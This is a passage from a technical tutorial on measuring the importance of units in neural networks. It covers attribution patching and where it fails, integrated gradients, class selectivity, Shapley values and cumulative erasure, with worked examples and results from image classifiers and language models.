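Kramár and colleagues use *attribution patching*, which is the first-order estimate with a replacement taken from another prompt. Scoring every unit takes two forward passes, one for each prompt, and one backward pass. A replacement of zero requires no second prompt, so one forward and one backward pass are enough. The 1,000 prompts above then need 2,000 passes instead of 350 million.

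Pruning methods estimated the effect of removing parts of a network long before language models. Skeletonization uses first derivatives of the error, and Optimal Brain Damage uses second derivatives.

### Where the estimate fails

The estimate assumes that the slope at the unit's current activation stays constant as the activation goes to zero. The three-unit network is simple enough that we can compare the estimates with the true effects. The last row of the table adds a case in which one unit supplies the entire margin of 10 on a single example.

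| Unit erased | Actual rise in mean loss | First-order estimate | With second-order term |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.763 | +0.569 | +0.782 |
| C | −0.167 | −1.320 | −0.151 |
| Sole source of a margin of 10 | +0.693 | +0.0005 | +0.003 |

In the last row, the network gives the correct answer a probability of 0.99995. Its output is *saturated*, meaning that a small change in the margin barely changes the loss, so the slope is nearly zero. Removing the unit reduces the margin to zero, and the probability of the correct answer falls to 0.5. The first-order estimate is about 1,500 times too small, and adding the second-order term doesn't fix it, because the curvature at that point is also nearly zero.

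For C, the estimate has the right sign but exaggerates the benefit of erasure nearly eightfold, so such estimates need caution when searching for harmful units. On examples 3 and 4, where the network is wrong, the slope is steep, and the estimate assumes it stays constant until the unit is fully erased. It therefore predicts that the loss will fall by 3.66 on each example, which is impossible because the loss starts at only 1.31 and cannot go below zero.

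All three first-order estimates are below the true values because the loss is a convex function of a unit's activation when the unit feeds the final scores directly through weights. A convex function curves upwards and never falls below its tangent line. In the last hidden layer of such a network, the first-order estimate can therefore make a unit look more harmful than it is, but never less. A shortlist of all the units with negative estimates will contain every harmful one, along with false alarms. This guarantee doesn't hold for units in earlier layers, whose activations pass through further functions on the way to the output.

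Saturation can also occur inside the network. The unit from the previous section whose value stayed near 5 fed another unit computing ReLU(11 − 2*a*). When *a* is 6, the total is −1, so the output is 0 and stays there under small changes in *a*. The slope and curvature along this route are therefore zero, but setting *a* to 0 raises the output to 11. Kramár and colleagues found the same kind of error in attention, where the weight a head gives to a token can be so close to 0 or 1 that the slope almost vanishes. They fixed it by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the steps after them.

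Kramár and colleagues also found that estimates of a unit's effect can fail when its direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. A unit may affect the output directly and also have an opposite effect through later layers. Suppose the direct effect is +1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, so the true total is +0.10. If the estimate of the indirect effect is 10% too large in magnitude, at −0.99, the estimated total is +0.01, a tenth of the true value. Kramár and colleagues reduce this problem by repeating the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and averaging the absolute values of the resulting estimates. Averaging over many prompts also helps, because cancellation tends to depend on the prompt.

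Zhang and Wang measured the errors in the estimated effects in models of up to 9 billion parameters. For the five components with the largest true effects, mostly attention heads, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects. In Llama-3.1-8B it was about 20% on two tasks and 53% on a task about recalling facts. One head in GPT-2 ranked 7th by its true effect but 27th by its estimated effect, which was 4.4 times too small.

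The analysis uses the log probability of the correct token instead of the loss, which reverses the signs but leaves the expansion unchanged. Most of the error in the estimates came from how later layers responded to the change. The curvature of the component's own activation function was almost uncorrelated with that of the whole network, and using it to correct the estimates made them worse.

Adding the true second-order term usually helped. It cut the error from 18% to 12% on GPT-2's indirect object identification task. In Pythia-410M, a small model, the change in activation was too large for the expansion to work, and the correction raised the error from 22% to 47%. For hidden units measured after their activation function, where experimenters erase them, the correction reduced the error by only 2% to 7%. Zhang and Wang attribute this to the loss being close to linear in those activations.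 Kramár and colleagues also chose to measure units there for the sake of linearity. First-order estimates may therefore be more accurate for hidden units than for attention heads, though a small second-order correction doesn't rule out saturation, as the margin of 10 shows.

### Averaging the slope along the way

A more thorough repair is to measure the slope at many points between the unit's activation and zero. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the exact effect of erasing a unit is

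L(0) − L(a) = −a × (average slope of L between 0 and a)

This is the idea behind *integrated gradients*, which *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced for inputs such as pixels. The method moves the input in a straight line from a baseline, such as a black image, to the actual image. It averages the gradient along the line and multiplies each pixel's average slope by the distance that pixel moved:

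IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂x_i dt

Integrated gradients give each pixel a share of the change in the network's output F between the baseline x′ and the input x. The shares add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called *completeness*. If only one variable differs from the baseline, it receives the whole change, as *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions to Internal* (2022) confirms. So when one hidden unit moves to zero and everything else stays fixed, integrated gradients give the exact effect of erasing it.

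In practice, a computer takes the slope at a limited number of points. Li, Pang and colleagues use 16, scaling the unit to 1/16 of its activation, then 2/16, and so on up to its full value. Their F is the probability of the correct option, so a positive result means erasing the unit lowers that probability. For the saturated unit with a margin of 10, sixteen such steps give an estimated rise in loss of 0.545, which is below 0.693 but much closer to it than 0.0005. Taking each slope in the middle of its step instead of at the end gives 0.689. *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019) repeats a rule of thumb that 20 to 300 steps are needed to come within 5% of the integral.

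For a single unit, though, erasing it directly takes less computation. The exact effect is L(0) − L(a), and one extra forward pass with the unit set to zero gives L(0). Computing sixteen slopes takes sixteen forward and sixteen backward passes. Applying the formula to 350,000 units one by one would take far more computation than erasing each one directly.

The method saves work only when the experimenter scales many units together, such as a whole layer, and collects all their slopes from the same passes. The shares then add up to the effect of erasing the entire layer, so a unit's share can differ from the effect of erasing it alone. On example 1 of the three-unit network, scaling A, B and C together gives A a share of +0.430, while erasing A alone raises the loss by 0.265. The shares also depend on the path the layer takes to zero. A single unit can only move along a line, so its total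 is the same whatever the steps, but a layer can take many paths. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) notes that completeness holds for every such path, so the total stays the same while its division among the units can change.

### Estimating first and erasing afterwards

Kramár and colleagues use the first-order estimates only to decide which components to test first. They rank the components by the size of the estimate, then intervene on each in turn. If a highly ranked component has little effect, the direct test shows this with one forward pass per prompt. A component with a large effect and a small estimate is a worse problem because it would go untested. They therefore intervene on random subsets of the remaining components and use the results to put a statistical limit on the size of any missed effect. In models from 410 million to 12 billion parameters,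 ranking by gradient found the most important components with less computation than the other search methods they tried.

Zhang and Wang suggest treating an estimate as unreliable when its second-order term is large relative to its first-order term. For zero erasure, the ratio of their sizes is |a(d²L/da²)| / |2(dL/da)|. In Pythia-410M, flagging components with a ratio above 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half. However, this flagged 40% of all components, and only about a third of those had estimates that far off.

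They then correct the flagged estimates with the second-order term. Direct erasure looks like the better choice here, because by their own count the correction takes two backward passes for each attention head on each prompt, while intervening on the head takes one forward pass and gives the exact answer. Direct erasure also looks better than integrated gradients applied to one head at a time, which they estimate takes about 25 days on a single graphics processor for each task in an 8-billion-parameter model.

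To find harmful units, the ranking should keep the sign of the estimate. An experimenter would average −a(dL/da) over the examples, take the units with the most negative averages, and erase each in turn, recording accuracy and mean loss. Many will prove to be false alarms, like a more extreme version of C, so the gradient estimate alone should never count as evidence that removing a unit improves the network.

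## Reading single-unit scores: overall accuracy, single classes and selectivity

An importance score is an average over the test examples, so it can be small even when erasing the unit has a large effect on a few of them. With image classifiers, researchers can check for this by computing a unit's class scores, which are its accuracy scores on the images of each class alone. If every class has the same number of test images, the overall score is the mean of the class scores. Losing all accuracy on one class therefore lowers overall accuracy by at most 10 percentage points when there are ten classes and 0.1 points when there are a thousand.

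### A digit classifier, one unit at a time

Meyes and colleagues compared overall accuracy with accuracy on each digit in a small digit-recognition network. After training on 60,000 images, the network classified 94.64% of 10,000 test images correctly, with accuracy on individual digits ranging from 91.4% for 8s to 98.4% for 1s. They then erased the 20 units of the first hidden layer one at a time.

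Erasing unit 12, the most important unit, lowered overall accuracy by 44.5 points. Accuracy fell by more than 80 points on 1s, 4s, 7s and 9s, by around 30 on 6s and 8s, and by less than 10 on the other four digits. The network almost entirely lost the ability to recognize some digits but could still read others nearly as well as before, which the overall figure alone doesn't show.

Erasing unit 19 lowered overall accuracy by 11.6 points, mostly through errors on 1s. Each digit makes up about a tenth of the test set, so misclassifying every image of one digit would lower accuracy by about as much. Erasing unit 20 caused a similar drop of 14.6 points but affected only some of the 1s, 6s and 9s. Meyes and colleagues plotted the test images on a map that places similar images close together, and most of the new errors within each digit appeared close together. The unit probably helped the network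 recognise a particular way of writing those digits, so even a class score can average over groups that an erasure affects differently. Some erasures also raised accuracy on one digit while lowering it overall.

Erasing unit 6 lowered accuracy by only 1.4 points, and erasing units 11, 13 and 18 had similarly small effects. A low score can mean that the network doesn't use a unit, or that other units can compensate for its loss, as A and B did for each other in the three-unit example. Here the first explanation is more likely, because the incoming weights of these four units had hardly changed from their random starting values. Meyes and colleagues then trained 20 more networks and found that, across the 400 units in the first hidden layers, erasing a unit generally did more harm if training had greatly changed the distribution of its incoming weights.

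### Class selectivity as a predictor of importance

Unit 19 is easy to interpret because it behaves almost like a detector for the digit 1. Yet erasing it did much less overall damage than erasing unit 12, whose role is harder to describe. Morcos and colleagues asked whether units that respond mainly to one class are generally more important than others. They measured a unit's *class selectivity* with a formula adapted from neuroscience:

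selectivity = (μ_max − μ_−max) / (μ_max + μ_−max)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activation on the class it responds to most, and μ_−max is its average activation across all the other classes. For a feature map, they first averaged over the whole map. ReLU activations cannot be negative, so selectivity ranges from 0, for a unit with the same average on every class, to 1, for a unit that is active on only one class. A unit that averages 9 on cats and 1 on everything else has a selectivity of (9 − 1)/(9 + 1) = 0.8.

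The formula leaves out several things that affect importance. A unit that averages 0.09 on cats and 0.01 elsewhere also has a selectivity of 0.8, and setting all its outgoing weights to zero wouldn't change that. A unit that outputs 0 on every image except one photograph of a cat has a selectivity of 1. But as Morcos and colleagues acknowledge, a unit with some information about many classes gets a low value. For example, a unit that outputs 5 on five of ten classes and 0 on the rest narrows the answer down to five classes, but its selectivity is only 0.38.

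The meaning of a selectivity value also depends on the number of classes in the dataset. A unit with a selectivity of 0.8 has half of its total activation on its preferred class if there are ten equally common classes, but only 2.4% if there are 365.

Morcos and colleagues set units to zero one at a time and compared the resulting rise in test loss with the unit's selectivity. They used Spearman's correlation, which compares two rankings and is 1 if they match, −1 if one reverses the other and 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.095 in a fully connected network trained on MNIST, the handwritten digits that Meyes and colleagues also used, and −0.428 in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. In a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, erasing highly selective feature maps again did no more harm than erasing unselective ones.

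The CIFAR-10 figure needs careful interpretation because units in later layers were more selective and erasing them did less harm. Pooling units from all layers would therefore give a negative correlation even if selectivity made no difference within any layer. Morcos and colleagues analysed each layer separately and found that early layers accounted for most of the negative relationship and later layers showed none.

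Replacing selectivity with *mutual information* gave similar results. Mutual information measures how much information a unit's activation carries about the class, and it can be high for units that are informative about several classes. So the weak correlations aren't simply due to selectivity failing to capture such units.

Morcos and colleagues also suggested that highly selective units might harm a network's performance. The correlations show only that erasing a selective unit tends to do no more damage than erasing any other, not that it improves performance. As further evidence, they noted that batch normalisation, which often helps networks perform well on new data, made feature maps less selective. That evidence is indirect, since batch normalisation changes much else about how a network trains.

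### The bed unit

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, argued against using overall performance to judge the effect of a selective unit. One of their networks was AlexNet, an early convolutional network, trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene. One feature map in its last convolutional layer responded to beds. Erasing this map lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms.

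These large drops barely change overall accuracy because each is divided by the number of classes. The 23-point drop on youth hostels adds 23/365, or 0.06 points, to the overall fall, and the drop on bedrooms adds another 0.04.

Other units in AlexNet showed the same pattern. No single erasure lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1 point. But for more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, erasing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points. Erasing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points.

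Zhou and colleagues confirmed the earlier result that erasing more selective units affects overall accuracy slightly less than erasing other units. However, the more selective a unit was, the more its erasure tended to reduce accuracy on the worst-affected class. The sum of the absolute values of a unit's incoming weights predicted both the overall loss of accuracy and the loss on that class. This fits the finding in the digit networks that the units whose weights changed most during training were usually the most important.

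The two results about selectivity are compatible, largely because of arithmetic. A unit with a selectivity of 1 already outputs 0 on every image outside one class, so setting it to zero cannot affect any other class. With 365 equally common classes, removing the unit can lower overall accuracy by at most 1/365, or 0.27 percentage points, even if the network then gets every image of that class wrong. High selectivity therefore limits which classes removal can harm and how much it can lower overall accuracy. It doesn't guarantee a large drop in any class's accuracy, so the large drops in single classes are an empirical finding.

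Looking only at the worst class exaggerates the effect somewhat. The scene dataset has 200 test images per class. If an erasure changed whether the network was right on 5% of them, with gains and losses equally likely, most classes would move by a point or two, and the worst of the 365 would probably lose about 5 points by chance. On ImageNet, with 1,000 classes and 50 test images each, the worst class would lose about 10. Drops of 15 to 50 points are too large to explain this way.

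Zhou and colleagues also addressed this problem directly by erasing random mixtures of the units in a layer and recording the drop in accuracy for the worst-affected class each time. Erasing real units caused larger worst-class drops than erasing mixtures, although both were equally likely to hit one class hard by chance. Individual units therefore seem to specialise to some extent.

What a unit responds to is only a rough guide to which class will lose the most accuracy when the unit is removed. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict that class from the unit's selectivity for each of the 365 classes. They trained it on units from three networks, and it was right for 38% of the units in two others, far more than random guessing would achieve. One reason may be that a unit can respond to something shared by several classes, such as the beds that the bed unit detects, which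 appear in several kinds of scene.

Morcos and colleagues cautioned that they had tested selectivity for classes, and that their results might not apply to features such as beds. *Selectivity Considered Harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020), a later review of the evidence, cites a 2018 study by Ukita that supports this caution. In that study, erasing units tuned to the orientation of edges in an image did more harm than erasing units with weaker tuning.

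The experiments on AlexNet show that a network can depend on selective units for particular classes, but not that it had to learn such units. Zhou and colleagues also trained a version of AlexNet with dropout on half of the feature maps in the last convolutional layer. Erasing single maps from that layer then did much less damage to the worst-affected class, and the network's accuracy was only 2% lower than the original's.

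Batch normalisation also made the accuracy drop in the worst-affected class smaller, but that comparison is less certain because Zhou and colleagues describe erasing a unit by setting its weights and bias to zero, which may not silence it in a network with batch normalisation.

### Training with selectivity penalised or rewarded

Leavitt and Morcos argue that erasure cannot show whether a network needed to learn selective units, because the network's other weights were learned with the erased unit present. If several units share a class signal, erasing one of them can also hide that signal's importance.

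They changed the training instead, by adding a term to the loss:

total loss = usual loss − α × mean selectivity

The mean selectivity is averaged over the feature maps in each convolutional layer, then over the layers, so that wide layers don't dominate. Training minimises the total, so a negative α penalises selectivity and a positive α rewards it. The output layer was exempt because each of its units stands for one class and has to be selective. Leavitt and Morcos trained 20 networks at each setting of α and measured their accuracy on test images.

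Of the three convolutional networks used, ResNet18 was trained on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, and the other two were trained on CIFAR-10. The table shows the results of penalising selectivity.

| Network | Reduction in mean selectivity | Effect on test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | From 0.35 to 0.22 | Rose from 51.57% to 53.60% |
| ResNet18 | From 0.35 to 0.12 | No significant change |
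| ResNet20 | About 2.5-fold | No change |
| ResNet20 | About 20-fold | Fell by about 2% |
| VGG16 | 5-fold | Fell by 0.5% |
| VGG16 | 10-fold | Fell by about 1% |

Rewarding selectivity, by contrast, lowered accuracy. In ResNet18, even the smallest reward Leavitt and Morcos tried reduced it significantly, and the strongest brought it down to about 25%. They ruled out one simple explanation, that units had become selective by becoming inactive on nearly all images. Accuracy had already dropped at settings where most units were still active on at least 80% of images.

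A network could avoid the penalty by spreading a class signal across several units, so that no single unit looked selective. To check for this, Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer for the weighted mixture of units with the highest selectivity. That maximum also fell as the penalty grew, so the networks had not just moved the signal into mixtures. In the last two convolutional layers, however, the maximum was about the same at every penalty setting, probably because layers so close to the output have to carry some class signal.

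These experiments are strong evidence that image classifiers can work with much less class selectivity than they usually develop. They do not show that selective units in an ordinary network are unused. A network trained with the penalty might recognise youth hostels well without a bed unit, but when Zhou and colleagues erased the bed unit from their AlexNet, its accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 points.

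It is also unclear why the penalty improved accuracy on Tiny ImageNet. The penalty affects the training of every convolutional layer, so the gain may have come from something other than lower selectivity. The penalty did not improve accuracy on CIFAR-10. Leavitt and Morcos limit their conclusions to convolutional networks that classify images.

### Word categories and kinds of task in language models

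For language models, the equivalent question is whether some units matter mainly for one kind of word or task. The early evidence was mixed. According to Leavitt and Morcos, Dalvi and colleagues found in 2019 that erasing units selective for linguistic features did more harm than erasing less selective ones. In the same year, Donnelly and Roegiest got unclear results when they erased a well-known unit that responded to the sentiment of a text.

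More recent work usually chooses units by their estimated effect on the answer and then erases a large group of them together. It therefore doesn't test whether selectivity predicts importance. The group's score can show whether the damage is specific or general, but not how much any one unit contributed.

Saki Norouzi, Masjedi and Hitzler (2025), in *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs*, looked for units in Llama-3-8B that help determine the grammatical category of the next word. They gave the model unfinished sentences whose next word would clearly be a noun, verb, adjective or adverb. They used integrated gradients to find the units in each layer that contributed most to each prediction, then kept those that appeared often and were unevenly spread across the four categories. This left 5,228 units, or 1.1% of the hidden units in the model's MLP blocks.

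They then disabled all 5,228 units and counted how often the predicted word changed category. For comparison, they disabled the same number of randomly chosen units in each layer.

| Category | Selected units disabled | Random units disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Adjective | 59.2% | 4.1% |
| Verb | 46.3% | 4.5% |
| Adverb | 37% | 0.85% |
| Noun | 22.3% | 4.9% |
| Average | 41.2% | 3.6% |

So the effect doesn't come merely from losing 1.1% of the units. But the random units are a weak comparison, because Saki Norouzi and colleagues chose the other units partly for their strong influence on the output. Units with equal influence but no link to a particular category would have been a fairer comparison.

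The result also doesn't show that one set of units handles nouns and another handles verbs, since the experiment disabled the units for all four categories at once. The model may even have lost the ability to process the sentence altogether, which would also change the category of many predictions. A test of some other ability, such as arithmetic, could have ruled this out. Saki Norouzi and colleagues don't state what value replaced the activations, so some of the effect may come from the replacement.

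*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, published in August 2026, tests specificity better because it measures how each erasure affects many different tasks. The researchers used six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters and 46 tasks in four domains. Eight tested language, 20 tested formal reasoning (such as arithmetic, logic and computer code), nine tested reasoning about physical objects, and nine tested reasoning about people.

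Each task consisted of pairs of problems that differed in one detail, which changed the correct answer. For example, "The keys on the table" needs "are", while "The key on the table" needs "is". For each task, the researchers used attribution patching to estimate which units contributed most to the correct answer and selected the top 0.1%, between 1,311 and 2,523 units depending on the model. They then tested the model on a different task, replacing the selected units' activations with those from the altered version of each problem. The table shows the average fall in accuracy.

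| Domain of the erased units | Other tasks in the same domain | Tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | Under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |
| All pairs of tasks | 25.9% | 2.5% |

The selected units strongly influenced the output, but mostly on tasks like the one used to identify them. This is hard to explain if they were important for all tasks. Their selectivity was clearest for language and much weaker for physical and social reasoning, where erasing them did only about four times as much harm within the domain as outside it.

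The overall figure of 25.9% depends heavily on formal reasoning, whose 20 tasks account for 380 of the 580 pairs of tasks from the same domain. Giving each domain equal weight reduces the figure to about 19%, which is still about eight times the 2.4% for pairs from different domains.

An average over all tasks would hide most of the effect, as overall accuracy did for the bed unit. Erasing the units for one language task lowered accuracy on the other seven language tasks by 20.4%, but the average drop across all 45 remaining tasks would be only about 3.6%.

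The drops are probably larger than losing the information alone would cause, because each replacement value came from a problem with a different answer. But the difference between domains also appeared when the replacement values were zeros or averages.

A more serious concern is that tasks in the same domain often look alike. Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same prompt layout, and nine of the 20 formal tasks involve arithmetic or simple equations. Some of the units they share may process the wording or format instead of the reasoning. The researchers tried to address this by repeating the search for important units in GPT-2, which can represent the meanings of the words but cannot solve the reasoning problems. If vocabulary alone explained the groups, they should also have appeared in GPT-2, but its units separated only language from everything else. The researchers also found that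 similarity between prompts did not fully explain the overlap between units in the larger models.

The text that the larger models wrote after erasure is consistent with this. When the researchers erased units that supported language tasks, the models made grammatical mistakes but could largely still reason. When they erased units for physical reasoning, the models wrote well-formed sentences with wrong conclusions.

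## Erasing several units together to test for redundancy

A unit whose erasure changes nothing may still be useful. In the three-unit network, A and B each had an accuracy score of zero because either could compensate for the loss of the other. Deleting every unit with a score of zero would have removed both and lowered accuracy from 3/5 to 1/5. The experimenter has to erase several units in the same run to detect this redundancy.

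### The interaction of two units

Let E(i) be the importance score of unit *i*, and E(i, j) the score from erasing *i* and *j* together. The *interaction* of the two units is

I(i, j) = E(i, j) − E(i) − E(j)

If the interaction is zero, the effects of the two single erasures add up. If it is positive, erasing both units together does more harm than the sum of the single erasures, as happens when either unit can compensate for the loss of the other. For A and B, the interaction is 0.4 in accuracy and 0.405 in mean loss.

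A and C have a negative interaction in mean loss of about −0.84, because their single effects add up to a rise of about 0.60 but erasing both lowers the loss by 0.243. Much of A's usefulness comes from outweighing C. Once C is gone, erasing A lowers the mean loss from 0.440 to 0.364, so A goes from important to slightly harmful. Anyone removing units one after another should therefore recompute the scores after each removal.

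The interaction also depends on the measure. When the measure is the margin, the contributions of A and B add up, so their interaction is zero. Accuracy can also hide an overlap, because it can't fall below zero. If a network is right 90% of the time and erasing either of two units lowers accuracy by 50 points, erasing both can lower it by at most 90, so the interaction is negative however much the units overlap.

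### Shapley values

Testing pairs can miss redundancy among three or more units. If any one of three units can do a job alone, erasing two of them does no harm, and all three pairs have an interaction of zero.

The *Shapley value*, which the economist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide a group's winnings among its members, takes every combination into account. Imagine erasing all the units and then restoring them one at a time in a random order, noting how much performance changes as each returns. A unit's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders. With *n* units, and V(S) as the performance when only the units in the set S are in place, the formula is

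φ_i = (1/n) Σ_S [V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)] / C(n−1, |S|)

The sum runs over every set S that does not contain *i*, and C(n−1, |S|) is the number of such sets that are the same size as S.

For the three-unit network, this requires measuring the accuracy of eight versions. The network is right only when the margin is above 0, so the version with no units, whose margin is 0 on every example, is always wrong.

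| Units in place | None | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0 | 4/5 | 4/5 | 1/5 | 4/5 | 3/5 | 3/5 | 3/5 |

In a third of the orders, A comes first and adds 4/5 to the accuracy. In a sixth, A follows C alone and adds 2/5. In the rest, B is already there and A adds nothing. A's Shapley value is therefore 4/15 + 1/15 = 1/3, and B's is the same, although each scores 0 when erased alone. C adds 1/5 if it comes first and subtracts 1/5 otherwise, so its value is 1/15 − 2/15 = −1/15. The three values add up to 3/5, the accuracy of the whole network.

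The result depends on the accuracy of the network with no units. If its guesses were right half the time, A and B would get 1/6 each and C would get −7/30, because the values always add up to the difference in accuracy between the full network and the empty one. This effect is large with two classes but very small with a thousand, where guesses are almost always wrong.

Shapley values keep redundant units from looking useless, but they don't show which units are redundant. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation*, describe two extreme kinds of pair. In one, both units have the same output on every input. In the other, each unit is either on or off and carries no information about the class by itself, but the class depends on whether exactly one of them is on, a relationship called *exclusive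 or*.

The table compares these pairs with two units that contribute independently. Its values are based on the assumptions that the two classes are equally common, the full network is always right, either duplicate alone is enough for a correct answer, and the network guesses when both units are gone.

| Pair | Accuracy lost, one erased | Accuracy lost, both erased | Interaction | Shapley value of each |
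|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicates | 0 | 1/2 | +1/2 | 1/4 |
| Independent | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Exclusive or | 1/2 | 1/2 | −1/2 | 1/4 |

The Shapley value is 1/4 in every row, so only the interaction distinguishes the pairs. Duplicates also split the credit, so ten interchangeable units would each get a tenth of what one such unit would get alone. Deleting all ten because their values were small could still ruin the network.

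### Scoring 17,216 feature maps

In *Neuron Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou (2020) estimated these values for Inception-v3, an image classifier with 17,216 feature maps. An exact calculation would require testing 2^17,216 versions of the network, a number with more than 5,000 digits. To erase a map, they replaced its output with its average output.

Their method removes maps in a random order and records each change in accuracy on a random batch of 128 images. Removing about 10% of the maps at random was enough to ruin the network, so once accuracy fell below a threshold, they stopped and counted every remaining map in that order as contributing nothing. They also stopped sampling a map once it was clear whether it belonged in the top 100. Each of these shortcuts cut the computation by roughly a factor of ten.

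The calculation still took 21 hours on 100 machines with 12 processor cores each. Ghorbani and Zou say it used about 4.5 × 10⁷ forward passes, but they base this on 3,000 orders, most with fewer than 1,500 removals, which multiplies to only about a tenth of that. By either count, it took hundreds or thousands of times as much work as erasing each map once.

The network depended heavily on a few maps. Removing the 10 with the highest Shapley values lowered test accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 8%. Removing 20 random maps made no difference. Ghorbani and Zou also compared rankings for four individual classes, including zebras and carousels. Removing the maps with the highest Shapley values lowered accuracy on the class more than removing those with the highest single-erasure scores. This would be expected if interactions between maps matter, but they had only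 25 test images for each class, so one image changes a class's accuracy by four points.

Because the method stops early and counts contributions in more heavily damaged networks as zero, its estimates mostly reflect what a map contributes when up to about a tenth of the others are missing. That is probably the more useful quantity for someone planning to remove a modest number of maps.

### Pairs in a digit classifier

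Testing every pair is practical in a small layer. The first hidden layer of the digit classifier that Meyes and colleagues studied has 20 units and therefore 190 pairs. Units 4 and 16 had the largest interaction, meaning that the effect of erasing both exceeded the sum of the two single effects by more than for any other pair. For one of the pairs they describe, the network classified more than half of the 6s correctly with either unit erased but misclassified those images with both erased, so either unit was evidently enough for them.

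Accuracy gains from erasing units can also interact. Erasing unit 5 raised accuracy on the digit 5 by 3.14 percentage points, and erasing unit 10 raised it by 0.45. Erasing both raised it by 5.16 points, which is 1.57 more than the sum, or 14 of the test set's 892 images of a 5. However, erasing both seriously reduced accuracy on other digits.

Meyes and colleagues chose these pairs because they were striking. The pairs show that units in the layer can stand in for each other, but not how common this is among the 190 pairs.

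### Erasing units until none are left

A language model with 350,000 hidden units has about 61 billion pairs of units. Testing every pair on 1,000 prompts, at 1,000 forward passes a second, would take nearly 2,000 years. *Cumulative erasure* takes much less computation. The experimenter erases a growing share of the units in a random order, measures accuracy at each step, and repeats this with other orders. Accuracy stays high even after many units are erased if many can substitute for one another, or if many do nothing.

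Morcos and colleagues used such curves to compare networks that had learned real patterns with networks that had memorised their training data. To force memorisation, they shuffled some or all of the labels before training, which left no pattern linking those labels to the images. They measured accuracy on the training images, because nothing learned from random labels could apply to new images. All the curves therefore start close to 100% and end at the level of guessing.

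In networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, accuracy generally fell after fewer erasures if the labels had been shuffled, though the curves did not always follow the exact proportion of shuffled labels. Morcos and colleagues suggest that memorising thousands of unrelated labels takes up more of a network's capacity than learning a general rule, so a random erasure is more likely to remove something the network needs.

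The same relationship appeared without shuffled labels. Among 200 networks with the same layout trained on the original CIFAR-10, the five that did best on new images withstood cumulative erasure better than the five that did worst. Across another 192 networks trained with various settings, the area under the erasure curve had a rank correlation of 0.914 with test accuracy. Measuring this area might help in choosing settings without a separate test set, but Morcos and colleagues present the result as a first demonstration on a simple dataset.

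Dropout should encourage redundancy, since any unit may be missing during training. Morcos and colleagues tested this in digit classifiers trained with dropout rates of 10%, 20% and 30%, some on true labels and others on random labels, which they memorised. Erasing units did little harm to any network until the fraction erased exceeded its dropout rate. Beyond that, the networks that had memorised random labels deteriorated quickly. Those trained on true labels were much more robust, and their robustness was about the same at all three rates.

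Dropout protects a memorising network against the erasure of units only up to the dropout rate used in training. Morcos and colleagues suggest that such a network stores just enough copies of its information to survive dropout. Suppose three different units each hold a copy of some fact. Erasing 30% of the network's units at random destroys all three copies about 3% of the time, but erasing 60% does so about 22% of the time, and erasing 80% about 51% of the time.

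Curves from random removal can also miss a small group of essential units. Ghorbani and Zou trained SqueezeNet, a smaller image network, to classify faces by gender, randomly dropping half of its feature maps during training. The trained network tolerated losing almost half of its maps when those had the lowest Shapley values, but removing the 30 with the highest values still destroyed its performance.

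### Choosing the order of erasure

A flat curve does not show whether the erased units were redundant or idle. Amjad and colleagues addressed this by ranking units before erasing them. One of their rankings used *entropy*, which here is highest for a unit active on half of the inputs and zero for a unit that is always active or always inactive. Another used mutual information with the class. They erased units from the top or the bottom of each ranking and compared the results with those from erasing units in random order, averaging over 50 networks for each setting on MNIST.

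In networks with two hidden layers of 100 units, erasing the 50 lowest-ranked units of the second layer had a negligible effect. Activations in that layer varied a lot and carried plenty of information about the digit, so the erased units were not idle. Amjad and colleagues conclude that many of them were probably redundant. Erasing 80 random units from the first layer left accuracy 28.9 points lower than erasing 80 random units from the second.

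The order also made a large difference within the first layer. Erasing the 80 units with the lowest mutual information left accuracy 21.9 points higher than erasing 80 at random, while erasing the 80 with the highest left it 47.4 points lower. But in some larger networks trained on CIFAR-10, erasing first-layer units in order of mutual information was no better than erasing them in random order, and accuracy fell almost in a straight line. Amjad and colleagues suggest that these units may carry class information mainly in combination, as in the exclusive-or example.

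Ranking units from different layers together can be misleading. Entropy was usually lower in the first layer of the digit networks, so erasing the lowest-entropy units in the whole network removed nearly all of that layer. In networks trained with dropout, accuracy was 51.2 points lower after erasing 101 of these units than after erasing 101 random units. If the layers had not been compared, low-entropy units would have seemed to be the important ones.

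Amjad and colleagues use the shapes of these curves to form hypotheses about redundancy. That seems right, because a ranking of units scored one at a time cannot show which of them duplicate each other. The experimenter can then test a group suspected of redundancy by erasing its units separately and together.

### Droppable units and copied units

Erasing a unit can severely harm a network's performance even when another unit has identical activations. *Frivolous Units* (Casper, Boix et al., 2019) therefore distinguishes *prunable* units, which can be removed with little change to the network's answers, from *linearly redundant* units, whose activations are weighted sums of the activations of other units in the same layer.

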